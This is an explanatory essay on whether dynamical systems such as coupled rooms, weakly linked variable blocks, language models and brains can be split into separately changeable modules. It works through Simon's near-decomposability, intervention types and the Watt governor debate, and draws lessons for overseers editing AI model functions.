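# Can dynamical systems be divided into modules that can be changed separately, and what follows for AI oversight?

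## What does it mean to intervene on one part of a dynamical system?

A dynamical system is a set of variables and a rule that determines how they change over time. The system's state is the values of those variables at one moment. Examples include a swinging pendulum, a population of fish, the water in a bath and many artificial neural networks. The parts of such systems usually act on one another, so a change to one part tends to spread. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have nevertheless looked for modules, meaning parts that someone can change separately.

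The answer matters for AI oversight because an overseer may want to read one function of a system from its internal activity, repair a function that has gone wrong, or remove a dangerous one. All of this assumes that the overseer can access the function without disturbing the rest of the system. An edit meant to remove a model's knowledge of toxins fails if it also damages the model's knowledge of medicine, or if the knowledge of toxins returns a few thousand words later.

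### Two rooms that share a wall

A set of university course notes, *Introduction to linear systems*, models a house with two rooms, A and B. Each room loses heat to the outside, and heat also passes through the shared wall from the warmer room to the cooler. The notes give each of these routes a time constant, which is larger the better the insulation. Set every time constant to 2 and the outside temperature to 0, and put a heater of strength 1 in room B only. With x for the temperature of A and y for that of B, the rules become:

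x' = −x + 0.5y

y' = −y + 0.5x + 1

Here x' is the rate at which x changes. The term −x is all the heat A loses through its outer walls and the shared wall, 0.5y is the heat A gains from B, and the 1 in the lower equation is the heat from the heater.

The two rooms are coupled, meaning that the rate of change of each room's temperature depends on the temperature of the other. The coupling runs both ways, so there is feedback, in which heat from B warms A and some of it returns to B. The system is at equilibrium when both rates of change are zero, which happens at x = 0.67 and y = 1.33. Feedback accounts for part of y, since the heater would hold B at only 1 if A stayed at 0.

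The house reaches these temperatures from any starting point, so the equilibrium is an attractor, meaning a state or set of states that a system moves towards from a range of starting points. An attractor can also be a cycle, or a chaotic path that never repeats. Some systems never settle into an attractor. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) gives the example of the standard model of rabbits and wolves, in which the two populations rise and fall indefinitely without damping.

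Feedback between the two rooms is positive because warming one warms the other, and only heat losses limit it. A thermostat uses negative feedback. In *Negative feedback*, another set of course notes, the heater is in the living room and the thermometer is in the bedroom, so the heater turns down when the bedroom gets warm.

### Clamping, changing a rule, ablating

An intervention is a change made from outside the system to one of its variables or to the rule that governs that variable. Three kinds appear repeatedly in the literature on modules.

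Clamping holds a variable at a chosen value. Mooij and colleagues derive it by adding a term to the variable's equation that pulls it toward that value, in proportion to its distance from it, and then letting the strength of the pull grow without limit. The variable's usual causes then no longer affect it, while every other equation stays the same. In their wolves-and-rabbits example, to keep the number of wolves constant, a gamekeeper would have to shoot surplus wolves and release new ones from a reserve. In their example of a row of masses joined by springs, fixing one mass away from its resting place makes all the others settle at new positions. Activation patching, a common test on language models, is also a form of clamping, because it replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input.

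A clamp holds a variable fixed, while a shock pushes it for a moment and then stops. *Intervening and Letting Go*, by the philosopher Weinberger, draws this distinction and adds that releasing a variable is itself an action. His example is gas under a movable piston. While the piston is free, the weight on top determines the pressure, and the volume depends on the pressure. Pushing a pin through the cylinder to hold the piston still fixes the volume and also reverses the dependence, so the pressure now depends on the volume.

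The second kind of intervention changes a part's rule and leaves its variable free to move. *Causal models for dynamical systems* (Peters, Bauer and Pfister, 2020) defines an intervention as replacing one variable's equation or starting value while keeping all other equations. The new equation may weaken or strengthen a link, or give the variable different causes. The definition also covers clamping, as the case where the new rate of change is zero. Whoever intervenes this way has to know which equation governs which variable, and they can't learn this by observing a system at rest. Mooij and colleagues point out that once every rate is zero, nothing in an unlabelled list of equilibrium equations shows which one to replace.

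Ablation removes or silences a part to see which functions suffer; brain researchers call it a lesion. The simplest way to silence part of a network is to set its output to zero, which is a clamp at zero. But researchers ablate a part to learn what it was for, whereas they clamp a variable to learn how the rest of the system responds to its value. The result of an ablation depends on what takes the part's place. If room A vanished and left the shared wall facing the cold air, B would settle at 1, or at 2 if a builder also insulated that wall.

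The two rooms give different results under different interventions:

| Intervention | Rule for x afterwards | Rule for y afterwards | x settles at | y settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x' = −x + 0.5y | y' = −y + 0.5x + 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Clamp x at 1 | x = 1 | unchanged | 1 | 1.5 |
| Delete the link from y into x | x' = −x | unchanged | 0 | 1 |
| Silence A | x = 0 | unchanged | 0 | 1 |
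| Insulate the shared wall | x' = −0.5x | y' = −0.5y + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One burst of heat in A | unchanged | unchanged | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Deleting the link changes only the rule for x, but y changes too. When x falls to 0, y falls from 1.33 to 1 because B no longer gets any of its own heat back. The effect on y would be smaller if the links were weaker, which is the idea behind what Herbert Simon called near-decomposability.

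Silencing A leads to the same two temperatures as deleting the link, but the interventions are not equivalent. If a second heater, of strength 0.5, is then added to room A, A warms to 0.5 and B to 1.25 when the link has been deleted, but neither temperature changes when A has been silenced. Comparing only final states under one set of conditions therefore can't distinguish a part that has lost an input from one that has been silenced.

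### Separate changeability, selective effect, lasting effect

The claim that part of a system "can be changed separately" may mean any of three things, and the two-room example shows how they differ.

A part is separately changeable if someone can alter the rule that governs it without altering the rules of the other parts. Deleting the link from y into x on paper meets this condition, because the equation for y doesn't change. This is much harder in the house. The obvious way to stop heat from B reaching A is to insulate the wall, but the same constant for the wall appears in both equations, because the heat that A gains from B is heat that B loses. Insulation therefore changes both rules and makes B warmer, whereas the deletion on paper made B cooler. Reproducing that deletion in the house would require a cooling unit in A that removed exactly the heat arriving from B.

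Peters and colleagues find the same difficulty in the predator-prey model. Changing the rate at which prey reproduce alters only the equation for prey. Changing the rate of predation alters both equations, because predation in the model subtracts prey and adds predators. Even if the equations can be changed separately, someone still has to establish which actions in the world correspond to which interventions in the model (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025, *What is causal about causal models and representations?*).

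The choice of variables also matters. *Introduction to linear systems* observes that two coupled rooms cool almost as if they were two "virtual rooms" that cool independently. Here the virtual rooms are the sum of the temperatures, s = x + y, and their difference, d = y − x. Their rules, s' = −0.5s + 1 and d' = −1.5d + 1, are uncoupled. But deleting the link from y into x, which changed only one rule when the parts were rooms, changes both of these rules. So we have to decide what counts as a part before we can ask whether a system's parts can be changed separately.

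An intervention has a selective effect if it alters one function and leaves the others working. If each room's function is to hold its temperature, the deletion fails this test, because both temperatures changed. If B only needs to stay above 0.8, the deletion passes. Whether an effect is selective therefore depends on how the functions are described, and coarse descriptions make selective effects easier to find.

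Whether the effect looks selective also depends on when someone measures it. At the instant of the deletion, y does not move, because its rule is the same and x has not yet changed. One unit of time later, x has dropped from 0.67 to about 0.25, while y has dropped only from 1.33 to about 1.25. An experimenter who stopped there would report a nearly selective effect, but the report would be wrong once the system had settled.

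A lasting effect is one that the rest of the system does not undo. The deletion has a lasting effect, unlike the burst of heat. But a permanent change can also have a temporary effect. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, analyses a bath with the tap running and the drain open. Widening the drain makes water leave faster at first, but the water level then falls, which reduces the pressure at the drain until the outflow equals the inflow again. The wider drain permanently lowers the water level but has no long-term effect on the outflow. A lasting change in the outflow requires turning the tap. Similarly, in Weinberger's thermostat example, lighting an oven may warm the room after five minutes but make no difference after an hour.

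These properties do not imply one another. In the equations, the link can be deleted separately and the effect of deleting it lasts, but that effect is not selective if both temperatures matter. Evidence for one property in a brain or a language model therefore does not establish the other two.

### Networks that feed their output back

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units. Each unit's activity at the next step depends on the current activity of the other units, often on its own current activity, and on any outside input. The strengths of the connections, called weights, stay the same while the network runs. If we treat x and y as the activities of two units, 0.5 as the weight of each connection and 1 as a constant input, the equations for the two rooms describe a very small recurrent network in continuous time. What happened to y after the deletion can happen to any unit on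 a loop.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, has a different layout. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them once through a stack of layers, from first to last. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the number of layers between 6 and about 100, each with its own weights. Within this forward pass, later layers don't feed back into earlier ones, so a clamp on layer 10 can affect layer 11 but not layer 9. We can still treat the layer number as a kind of time, as Farid does, but the process stops after a short, fixed number of steps and follows a different rule at each, so it has no attractors in the strict, long-run sense.

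When a language model generates text, its output becomes part of its next input. A forward pass produces a probability for every possible next token, a sampler picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The state is the context, meaning all the text so far, and the weights are the fixed rule. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses "vertical" for change across the layers of one pass and "horizontal" for change from token to token, which is the only one of the two that involves feedback.

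Researchers have found attractor-like behaviour in this loop and in larger loops built around it. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on. Across several models, text lengths and prompts, the paraphrases ended up alternating between two small clusters of wordings. Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over, are the better-known case. The context never returns to an earlier state, because it keeps growing, so Farid applies the terms "loop" and "attractor" only to the most recent stretch of text.

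Text can also be a poor guide to the state beneath it. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a run of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, in a loop that feeds back a continuous signal instead of one chosen token. The most probable token kept repeating the same seven-token cycle, while the underlying state moved chaotically, with small differences growing from step to step. Language models are not usually run this way, but an observer who watched only the tokens would have thought the system was in a simple cycle.

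In the two rooms a burst of heat fades, but in a language model a brief disturbance can have lasting effects because the context grows. Disturbing a single forward pass may change one token, which then stays in the context and feeds into every later pass that still includes it. Conversely, a continuing intervention can fail to overcome the effect of what is already in the context. Farid tried three ways of breaking repetition loops in GPT-2, a small model from 2019: raising the sampler's temperature (which makes it less likely to choose the most probable token) when a loop began, deleting the text back to the start of the loop, and adjusting the temperature continuously by feedback. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the context keeps the model trapped, while the controllers act on the sampler's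 randomness. That fits the two temperature methods better than it fits deletion, which does change the context, though only from the point where the loop had become visible.

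## When do weakly linked parts behave independently?

Deleting a link in the two-room house changed both temperatures, but the changes would have been smaller if the links had been weaker. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied systems whose variables fall into blocks, with strong links inside each block and very weak links between blocks. They showed that in the short run, such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems, one for each block. In the long run, it behaves like a smaller system with just one variable per block.

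In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) summed up the result in two propositions. In the short run, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only through an aggregate of them, such as their average. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulating walls divide it into rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. In his table, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles in the same room at a rate of 100, and between cubicles on either side of a room wall at a rate of 1 or 2. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Once each room has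 settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

### Four variables in two pairs

Four variables are enough to show both timescales. Let a1 and a2 form pair A, and b1 and b2 form pair B. Each variable moves towards the variables it has links to, at a rate equal to the strength of the link times the gap between them. The link within each pair has strength 1, and each variable also has a link of strength 0.01 to its counterpart in the other pair:

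a1' = (a2 − a1) + 0.01(b1 − a1)

a2' = (a1 − a2) + 0.01(b2 − a2)

b1' = (b2 − b1) + 0.01(a1 − b1)

b2' = (b1 − b2) + 0.01(a2 − b2)

Adding and subtracting these equations gives four combinations of the variables that do not influence one another, like the "virtual rooms" in the house. Such a combination is a mode of the system, and each mode fades exponentially at its own rate:

| Mode | Rate at which it fades |
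|---|---|
| a1 + a2 + b1 + b2 | 0 |
| (a1 + a2) − (b1 + b2) | 0.02 |
| (a1 − a2) + (b1 − b2) | 2 |
| (a1 − a2) − (b1 − b2) | 2.02 |

The total stays constant because whatever one variable loses, another gains. The difference between the pairs halves every 35 units of time, while the difference within each pair halves about every 0.35 units.

Suppose a1 starts at 1 and the others at 0. By t = 3, a1 and a2 have almost met at about 0.49, while the average of pair B has reached only 0.01. By t = 200, both pairs' averages are about 0.25. In between, each average moves towards the other at a rate of 0.01 times the gap between them. These two averages form Simon and Ando's smaller system, and they are enough to predict how the whole system evolves from then on. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, call the two stages before the final equilibrium short-term stabilisation and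 middle-run evolution.

Now start all four variables at 0 and clamp a1 at 1.

| Time | Free run: average of A | Free run: average of B | Clamped run: a2 | Clamped run: average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The clamp eventually moves the far pair, B, exactly as much as the near one, but the effect looks selective at first, as it did with the deleted link in the house. At t = 3, B has hardly moved, and it keeps climbing after that. Making the weak links a hundred times weaker would delay the final effect about a hundredfold without making it any smaller.

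That result depends on the system being sealed, like Simon's building. Suppose each variable also has a pull towards 0 of strength 0.1, as if heat were leaking through the outer walls. With the same clamp on a1, a2 now settles at 0.90 and pair B at only about 0.09, because the pull on B towards 0 is ten times as strong as its links to A. So for an effect to stay selective, the links between parts must be weak compared with both the links inside them and whatever returns each part to its own resting value. Near-decomposability doesn't guarantee the second condition.

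### Which causes count as external

A variable in a causal model is exogenous if nothing else in the model affects it. Weinberger (2020), in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, argues that whether a variable is exogenous depends on the timescale. In his example, rainfall affects how much wheat a field produces. Over several years the wheat has no appreciable effect on the rain, so rainfall is exogenous. But over a century agriculture does influence the climate, so a model for that period would need an arrow from wheat back to rain.

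He describes two ways of moving between such models, both from earlier work by Simon and the computer scientist Yumi Iwasaki. "Exogenization" moves to a shorter timescale by treating very slow variables as constants and ignoring influences that are tiny over that period. "Equilibration" moves to a longer one by treating fast variables as already settled. In the free run of the four-variable system, someone who studies pair B for 3 units of time can exogenize pair A, whose average barely moves from 0.5. Someone who studies the system over 200 units can't, because B draws A's average down to 0.25, but they can safely equilibrate the differences inside each pair and keep only the two averages.

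Weinberger's bath can therefore have two correct causal diagrams. In the short run, depth is a cause of outflow, but once the water level has settled, inflow alone determines outflow.

Weinberger accepts that exogenization makes a false assumption, because the exogenized variables are not truly independent of the rest. But he denies that a better model could remove the dependence on timescale, since causal models are built from assumptions about independence. The four-variable system supports only part of this. Its four equations hold at every timescale, and the clamp on a1 replaces only one of them, so the timescale affects whether a selective effect appears in this system but not whether the equations can be changed separately.

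### How weak is weak enough?

There is no general threshold below which weakly linked parts behave independently. Meyer and Wessell measure how close a system is to being two separate parts by the share of total link strength that runs between them. If we count only links between different variables, that share is about 1% in the four-variable system. They stress that no particular value makes a system "nearly uncoupled", so the number is useful only for comparisons.

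Simon and Ando's theorem doesn't supply a threshold either. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, by Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, restates it by writing the matrix of links as A* + εC, where A* contains no links between blocks, C contains the links that A* leaves out, and ε is a small number that sets their strength. For any chosen accuracy, the system's short-run behaviour matches that of A* to that accuracy if ε is small enough, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the links in a given system are that weak. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, went further by relating the size of the error to the strength of the coupling between blocks and to properties of the blocks, including how far each block resists being split again. The links inside a block matter because the links between blocks are weak only relative to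 them. If the link between a1 and a2 also had strength 0.01, a1 would be linked no more strongly to a2 than to b1, and pair A would not be a block.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but common in nature. He explained why they are common with a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One makes his watches from stable subassemblies of about ten parts. The other has to start again whenever someone interrupts him. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, the second takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Complex things are therefore more likely to form if they are built up from stable pieces.

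The parable gives some reason to expect weakly linked parts in things that formed this way, and much less reason elsewhere. Even in biology the condition can fail. Shpak and colleagues applied the theorem to models of evolving populations and found that a wide range of them met its condition when mutation was rare, but that the condition was hard to meet when recombination shuffled genes between individuals. Simon noted an exception in economics, where the price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices of a few others, but consumption is strongly linked to most of the economy. A hub like this can connect parts that have no direct links to each other.

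### Weak links that decide where a part settles

Simon's two propositions allow parts to affect one another strongly in the long run. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, complain that people forget this and treat links between modules as unimportant because they are weak or few. We can't infer how one part will respond over time to changes in another just by counting the links in a system's structure. Even a few links can change the number, location or stability of a part's attractors.

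Watson and Pollack's model is a network of four genes, each either high or low. Genes 1 and 2 form one module, and genes 3 and 4 form the other. Each gene influences itself and its partner with strength 4, and influences each gene in the other module with strength 1. The probability that a gene will be high at the next step is the share of its incoming influence that comes from genes that are high now. Watson and Pollack define a module's stability as the probability that neither of its genes changes at the next step.

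Suppose genes 1 and 2 are low while 3 and 4 are high. Gene 1 receives 8 of its 10 units of influence from low genes, so it stays low with probability 0.8. The same is true of gene 2, and the stability of their module is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The other cases are as follows:

| Genes 1 and 2 | Stability if 3 and 4 are both low | Stability if one is high | Stability if both are high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
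| One high | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Both high | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 |

The most stable state of the first module changes completely with the state of the second. But it is always "both low" or "both high", so the module still limits what can happen inside it. Watson and Pollack measure this by comparing C, the number of states a module could be in, with C′, the number that could be the most stable in some context. Here C is 4 and C′ is 2. The module would be fully separable in this respect if C′ were 1, and wouldn't be a module at all if C′ were 4. They call the cases in between "modular interdependency".

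The 4 to 1 strength ratio in Watson and Pollack's model is not very weak coupling. With the strengths from the four-variable example, 1 and 0.01, the stability of "both low" when genes 3 and 4 are both high rises from 0.64 to 0.98, compared with 1 for "both high". The best state still changes with the context, and C′ is still 2 because it depends only on which state is best and not on the margin, but for many steps the difference would hardly be noticeable. The model is therefore consistent with Simon's short-run proposition, and Watson and Pollack say that it meets his criteria. It does give a reason not to infer from weak links that two parts will end up in unrelated states. Its two modules always agree in the end, because all-low and all-high are the only states that never change.

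Modules like these can still be the right units to change. In a related model, Watson and Pollack give each state of four genes a fitness score. The states with all four genes alike score 12, and a state with one module low and the other high scores 8. Changing any single gene in that state lowers the score to 6, so anyone improving the system gene by gene would get stuck there. Flipping a whole module at once raises the score to 12.

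Weak links can do more than this when a part is close to a threshold. Take a variable x with the rule

x' = x − x³ + 0.38 + 0.01y

where y belongs to another part of the system. While y is 0, x can rest at either −0.63 or 1.15. Setting y to 1 removes the lower resting point, and x, if it was there, creeps away and after about 25 units of time jumps to the upper one. If y then returns to 0, x stays up. A link of strength 0.01 has produced a large and lasting change. With 0.30 in the equation instead of 0.38, the same link would barely have moved x from its lower resting point.

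Nothing like this can happen in a linear system, where halving a push halves its effect. Simon and Ando proved their theorem for linear systems. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, Fisher (1963) obtained similar long-run results for one kind of nonlinear system, a model of prices, but these results don't cover nonlinear systems in general.

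### Finding modules from the spread of disturbances

If wiring is a poor guide, one alternative is to disturb the system and see where the disturbance spreads. *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems* (Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha, 2015) uses this idea to define perturbation modularity, a score for any proposed division of a system's variables into groups.

To compute the score, they pick a starting state, a length of time t and a set of small nudges, usually to one variable at a time. For each nudge, they run the system with and without it and record how much the two runs differ in each variable after time t. They then add up the differences within each group and express each sum as a share of the total. In a good division, the groups that held the disturbance at the start still hold it at time t. They therefore multiply each group's starting share by its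 share at time t, add the products and average over all the nudges. Finally, they subtract a baseline, computed from the average shares, so that a division can't score well just by having large groups.

Suppose the four-variable system is divided into pairs A and B, and each variable is nudged in turn. The nudged variable's pair holds all of the disturbance at the start and still holds 97% of it at t = 3. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 for two equal groups gives a score of 0.47. Treating all four variables as separate modules scores only 0.24 at that time. But at t = 0.1, before the nudge has spread much within a pair, four separate modules score 0.66 and the two pairs score 0.50. The pairs become the better division at about t = 0.35. They are still the best division at t = 200, but their score has dropped to 0.01 because the disturbance has spread almost evenly.

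Kolchinsky and colleagues found the same dependence on time in a larger and much less orderly system, with 80 variables that followed a chaotic rule. The variables were in eight groups of ten. Links within a group had a relative strength of 1, links between paired groups 0.01, and links between pairs of pairs 0.0001. The variables showed no strong correlations over 10,000 steps, so correlations would have been little help in finding the modules. The perturbation score recovered all three levels of grouping, each over its own range of times. After about 50 steps, the disturbances had spread throughout the system and the score was close to zero.

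Another of their systems was a ring of 100 variables with equal links between neighbours, so its wiring contained no groups. As it ran from a random state, stretches of the ring gradually became modules that kept disturbances inside them. Variables 1 to 40 had formed such modules by about step 2,000, but the others needed almost 7,000 steps. The wiring and the rule were the same throughout, so the best division depended on the state the system had reached. In a second ring, with stronger coupling and a more chaotic rule, disturbances spread all the way round in about 100 steps and no stable modules appeared.

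Small modules also merged into larger ones when Kolchinsky and colleagues nudged several neighbouring variables at once. This makes it hard to speak of *the* modules of a system without specifying a state, a timescale and a kind of disturbance. The score is also based on tiny nudges (0.0001 in these experiments) that change the state once and leave the rules alone. A high score therefore shows that small shocks stay local for a time, but not that someone could rewrite one module's rule, or clamp the module far from its usual values, with equally local results.

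The amount of data can also affect whether it is useful to treat parts as independent. Kolchinsky and Rocha (2011), in *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems*, asked which division of a system gives the best predictions when its rule must be learned from examples. Ignoring the links between groups causes some error, but a model that includes every link has more parameters to estimate. For a network of four on-off units, a model of the whole needs 240 parameters, while a model of two separate pairs needs only 24. The model of two pairs predicted best from about 4 observations up to about 215, after which the undivided model was better. A useful division into modules may therefore reflect the observer's limited data as well as how the system works.

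### Modes are not parts

Kolchinsky and Rocha also distinguish two ways of simplifying a system. One is to sort the existing variables into groups. The other is to look for combinations of the variables that are as independent of one another as possible and use them as new coordinates. The modes of the four-variable system are such coordinates, and they are perfectly independent.

Almost every linear system splits exactly into independent modes, however its variables are linked (some modes come in pairs that oscillate together), so having independent modes doesn't show that a system has weakly linked parts. Suppose we raise the weak links in the four-variable system from 0.01 to 1. The variables now form a ring with four equal links, and nothing distinguishes A and B as pairs. The system still has the same four independent modes, and only their rates have changed, to 0, 2, 2 and 4. The wide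 gap between slow and fast rates, which did show that the system had two weakly linked parts, has disappeared.

Meyer and Wessell use this slow stage to sort data into clusters. They build a matrix of how strongly the items belong together, let a set of values evolve under it, and group the items whose values have become nearly equal. In the four-variable system at t = 3, this method would group a1 with a2 and b1 with b2. The ring of equal links never reaches a point where the values form separate pairs like this, because the pairs merge as fast as each one settles.

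Each mode is also spread over all four variables. Pushing a1 alone disturbs every mode equally. Disturbing only the slow mode requires raising a1 and a2 and lowering b1 and b2, all by the same amount. Changing the rate of one mode without affecting the others requires altering all sixteen coefficients in the four equations, including those between a1 and b2, which have no direct link.

How much this matters depends on what an intervener can directly change. In Simon's building, pushing a single mode would require a heater or cooler in every cubicle. In an artificial neural network, software can add a chosen pattern to the activity of thousands of units in one step, so a combination of units may be as easy to push as a single unit. But changing the rule that governs a combination still means changing the weights of all its units, and those weights also affect other combinations.

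## Do brains and bodies in constant feedback have separate components?

Brains may not be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Many areas of the cortex are connected in both directions, and every movement of the body changes what the senses pick up next. Since the 1990s, some philosophers and cognitive scientists, called dynamicists, have argued that it is a mistake to look for components in a system with this much feedback. Their opponents, the mechanists, explain a system by finding its parts and working out what each one does.

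People in this debate often conflate two claims. One is that a system is best explained as a whole, because explaining it part by part would leave out what matters. The other is that its parts can't be changed separately. The two-room house shows that the first can be true without the second. We can't explain room A's temperature without mentioning room B, but we can delete the link into A from the equations and leave B's rule unchanged.

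### A steam engine that regulates its own speed

The dynamicists' favourite example is the Watt governor, a device for keeping a steam engine at a steady speed when its load or steam supply varies. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage attached to them begins to close the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

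In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor. The computational governor measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to adjust the valve, adjusts it and starts again. A separate sub-agent, which philosophers call a homunculus, could perform each operation.

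The Watt governor has no such sequence. Van Gelder described the arms with one equation:

θ'' = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ'

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, θ' is the rate at which it changes, and θ'' is the rate at which θ' changes. The engine's speed is ω, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them back down, and the third stops them from swinging forever. At a constant speed, the arms settle where the first two terms balance. Arms 30 cm long settle at about 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, 53° at 70 turns and 62° at 80.

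The engine's speed therefore affects the arms, and the arms affect the engine's speed through the valve, all at the same time. Van Gelder thought this relationship too subtle to describe by saying that the arm angle *represents* the speed. He also thought that a device with any one of representation, computation, step-by-step operation or division into homunculi will normally have the others. In his view, the Watt governor has none of them. It runs continuously, with no natural point at which one operation ends and the next begins. If a device can control an engine without homunculi, perhaps the brain controls behaviour without them. Van Gelder did not claim that the governor thinks.

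The example shows that a system can perform a task without following the steps a programmer would have written, but it doesn't show that the system lacks separate parts. Van Gelder himself introduced the equation for the arms by imagining them disconnected from the valve, so that the engine's speed no longer depended on them. The same equation holds when the arms are connected to the valve.

An engineer could also shorten the arms from 30 cm to 20 cm, which would change the equation for the arms but not the one for the engine. The shorter arms would have to turn about 86 times a minute to reach the angle that the longer ones reach at 70, so the engine would settle at a higher speed. The arms can be changed separately, even though changing them affects the whole loop.

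### Parts that do unexpected jobs

Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, replied that the Watt governor does have homunculi, in the only sense that a mechanistic explanation needs. The valve controls the flow of steam, the flywheel turns at a certain speed, and the arms move out as the flywheel turns faster. The governor needs the arms to convert the engine's speed into a form that the linkage can use to move the valve.

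None of these jobs appears on the computational governor's list. For example, no part compares the actual speed with a desired speed, and the speed at which the engine settles depends on the arms, the linkage, the valve and the load together. Someone who drew up the list in advance would not find a part to match each item, and might conclude that the governor has no parts. Bechtel accepts van Gelder's point that a task can be divided in different ways and that an analysis done in advance may choose the wrong one. He thinks the same applies to the brain, and cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's advice to look for a neural logic of language instead of a linguistic one.

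Bechtel and Robert Richardson had already described how scientists arrive at mechanistic explanations in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Scientists work out which component tasks a system has to perform (decomposition) and find the parts that perform them (localization). They often begin by assigning a whole activity to a single part, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. New evidence then leads them to divide up the activity. In 1874 Carl Wernicke assigned several language tasks to different areas, with processing running in one direction. Later researchers often discover feedback between the parts, and Bechtel and Richardson call a system with such feedback an "integrated system".

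The parts of an integrated system have only what Bechtel calls first-order independence. We can say what each one does, but the others may constantly modulate its activity. Bechtel stresses that these parts are not modules in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's sense, which work without drawing on information from the rest of the mind.

First-order independence sounds like Simon's short-run independence, but Bechtel gives no way to measure it and doesn't say how strongly other parts can modulate a part before it no longer makes sense to say that the part has its own job. He also takes a part's job to be its contribution to the whole, which we can often identify without knowing whether anyone could change that part alone. His reply to van Gelder succeeds as a defence of explanation by parts, but the evidence that the governor's parts can be changed separately comes from its equations.

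### Between isolation and total connection

The psychologist Guy Van Orden and his colleagues criticised two methods that researchers use to identify separate components. Their main target was double dissociation, which infers separate processes from contrasting patterns of damage. They also criticised subtraction in brain imaging, in which researchers subtract the activity recorded during one task from the activity recorded during another and treat what remains as the location of whatever the tasks do not share. They argued that both methods assume each ability has a single cause of its own. That assumption is false if brain processes constantly cause one another, and Van Orden and his colleagues took the brain's many return connections as a sign that they do.

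Bechtel concedes that networks built as a single system can produce double dissociations, so a double dissociation alone doesn't prove that two pathways are completely separate. But he objects that Van Orden and his colleagues consider only the two extremes of fully isolated processing streams and a system in which everything interacts with everything else.

Bechtel's main example of something in between is the macaque's visual system. The map that Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published in 1991 shows 32 areas and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all those possible, and most of them run both ways. Even so, different areas seem to process colour, shape and movement. The return connections also start and end in different layers of the cortex from the forward ones. Bechtel takes this as one reason to think that the return connections do a particular job and don't just blend the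 areas into a single whole.

This map is evidence against total connection, but weaker evidence that anyone could change the areas separately. Researchers worked out what the areas do mainly by recording from single cells, and later by imaging. These methods show that activity in one area varies with colour and activity in another with movement, but not how altering the colour area would affect the processing of movement.

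Deacon's evidence about language is more direct, because it comes from interventions. Electrical stimulation adds noise to a small patch of cortex, and stimulating different patches disrupts different aspects of language. Near the motor cortex, it interferes with the movements of speech. Farther away, in front and behind, it begins to affect grammar and meaning. Patches where stimulation has the same effect form roughly concentric regions.

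Deacon hypothesizes that patches in the same region excite one another through return connections until they settle into an attractor, then pass the result towards the areas that control speech. If that is correct, the parts of the language system are regions that settle quickly internally and exchange results more slowly, much as Simon's rooms do. But each part would have one piece in front of the motor cortex and another behind it, so dividing the brain into neighbouring blocks would miss these parts. Bechtel uses the case to argue that mechanists need dynamical models to work out how each region settles.

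*Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind* (Bammel, 2024) revives Van Orden's objection and applies it to the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgment. Greene holds that one process produces quick emotional judgments, such as that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others, and that a separate process produces slower judgments about consequences. Part of his evidence is that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex make more judgments about consequences, while patients with damage to the hippocampus make more emotional judgments.

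Bammel accepts that both areas contribute to the judgments in question. But each area may be only one of many contributors, and the others could be largely the same for both kinds of judgment. We could conclude that the two kinds come from independent processes only if we assumed that each has a single cause, which is what the evidence was supposed to establish.

His alternative comes from the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, who treats a network of areas, rather than a single area, as the basic unit. When someone reads, several areas synchronise into a network, which dissolves when the reading stops. Some of the same areas may then join a different network for a different task. Vision always involves the primary visual cortex, so a network's membership isn't arbitrary, but an area can't be permanently matched with a single function.

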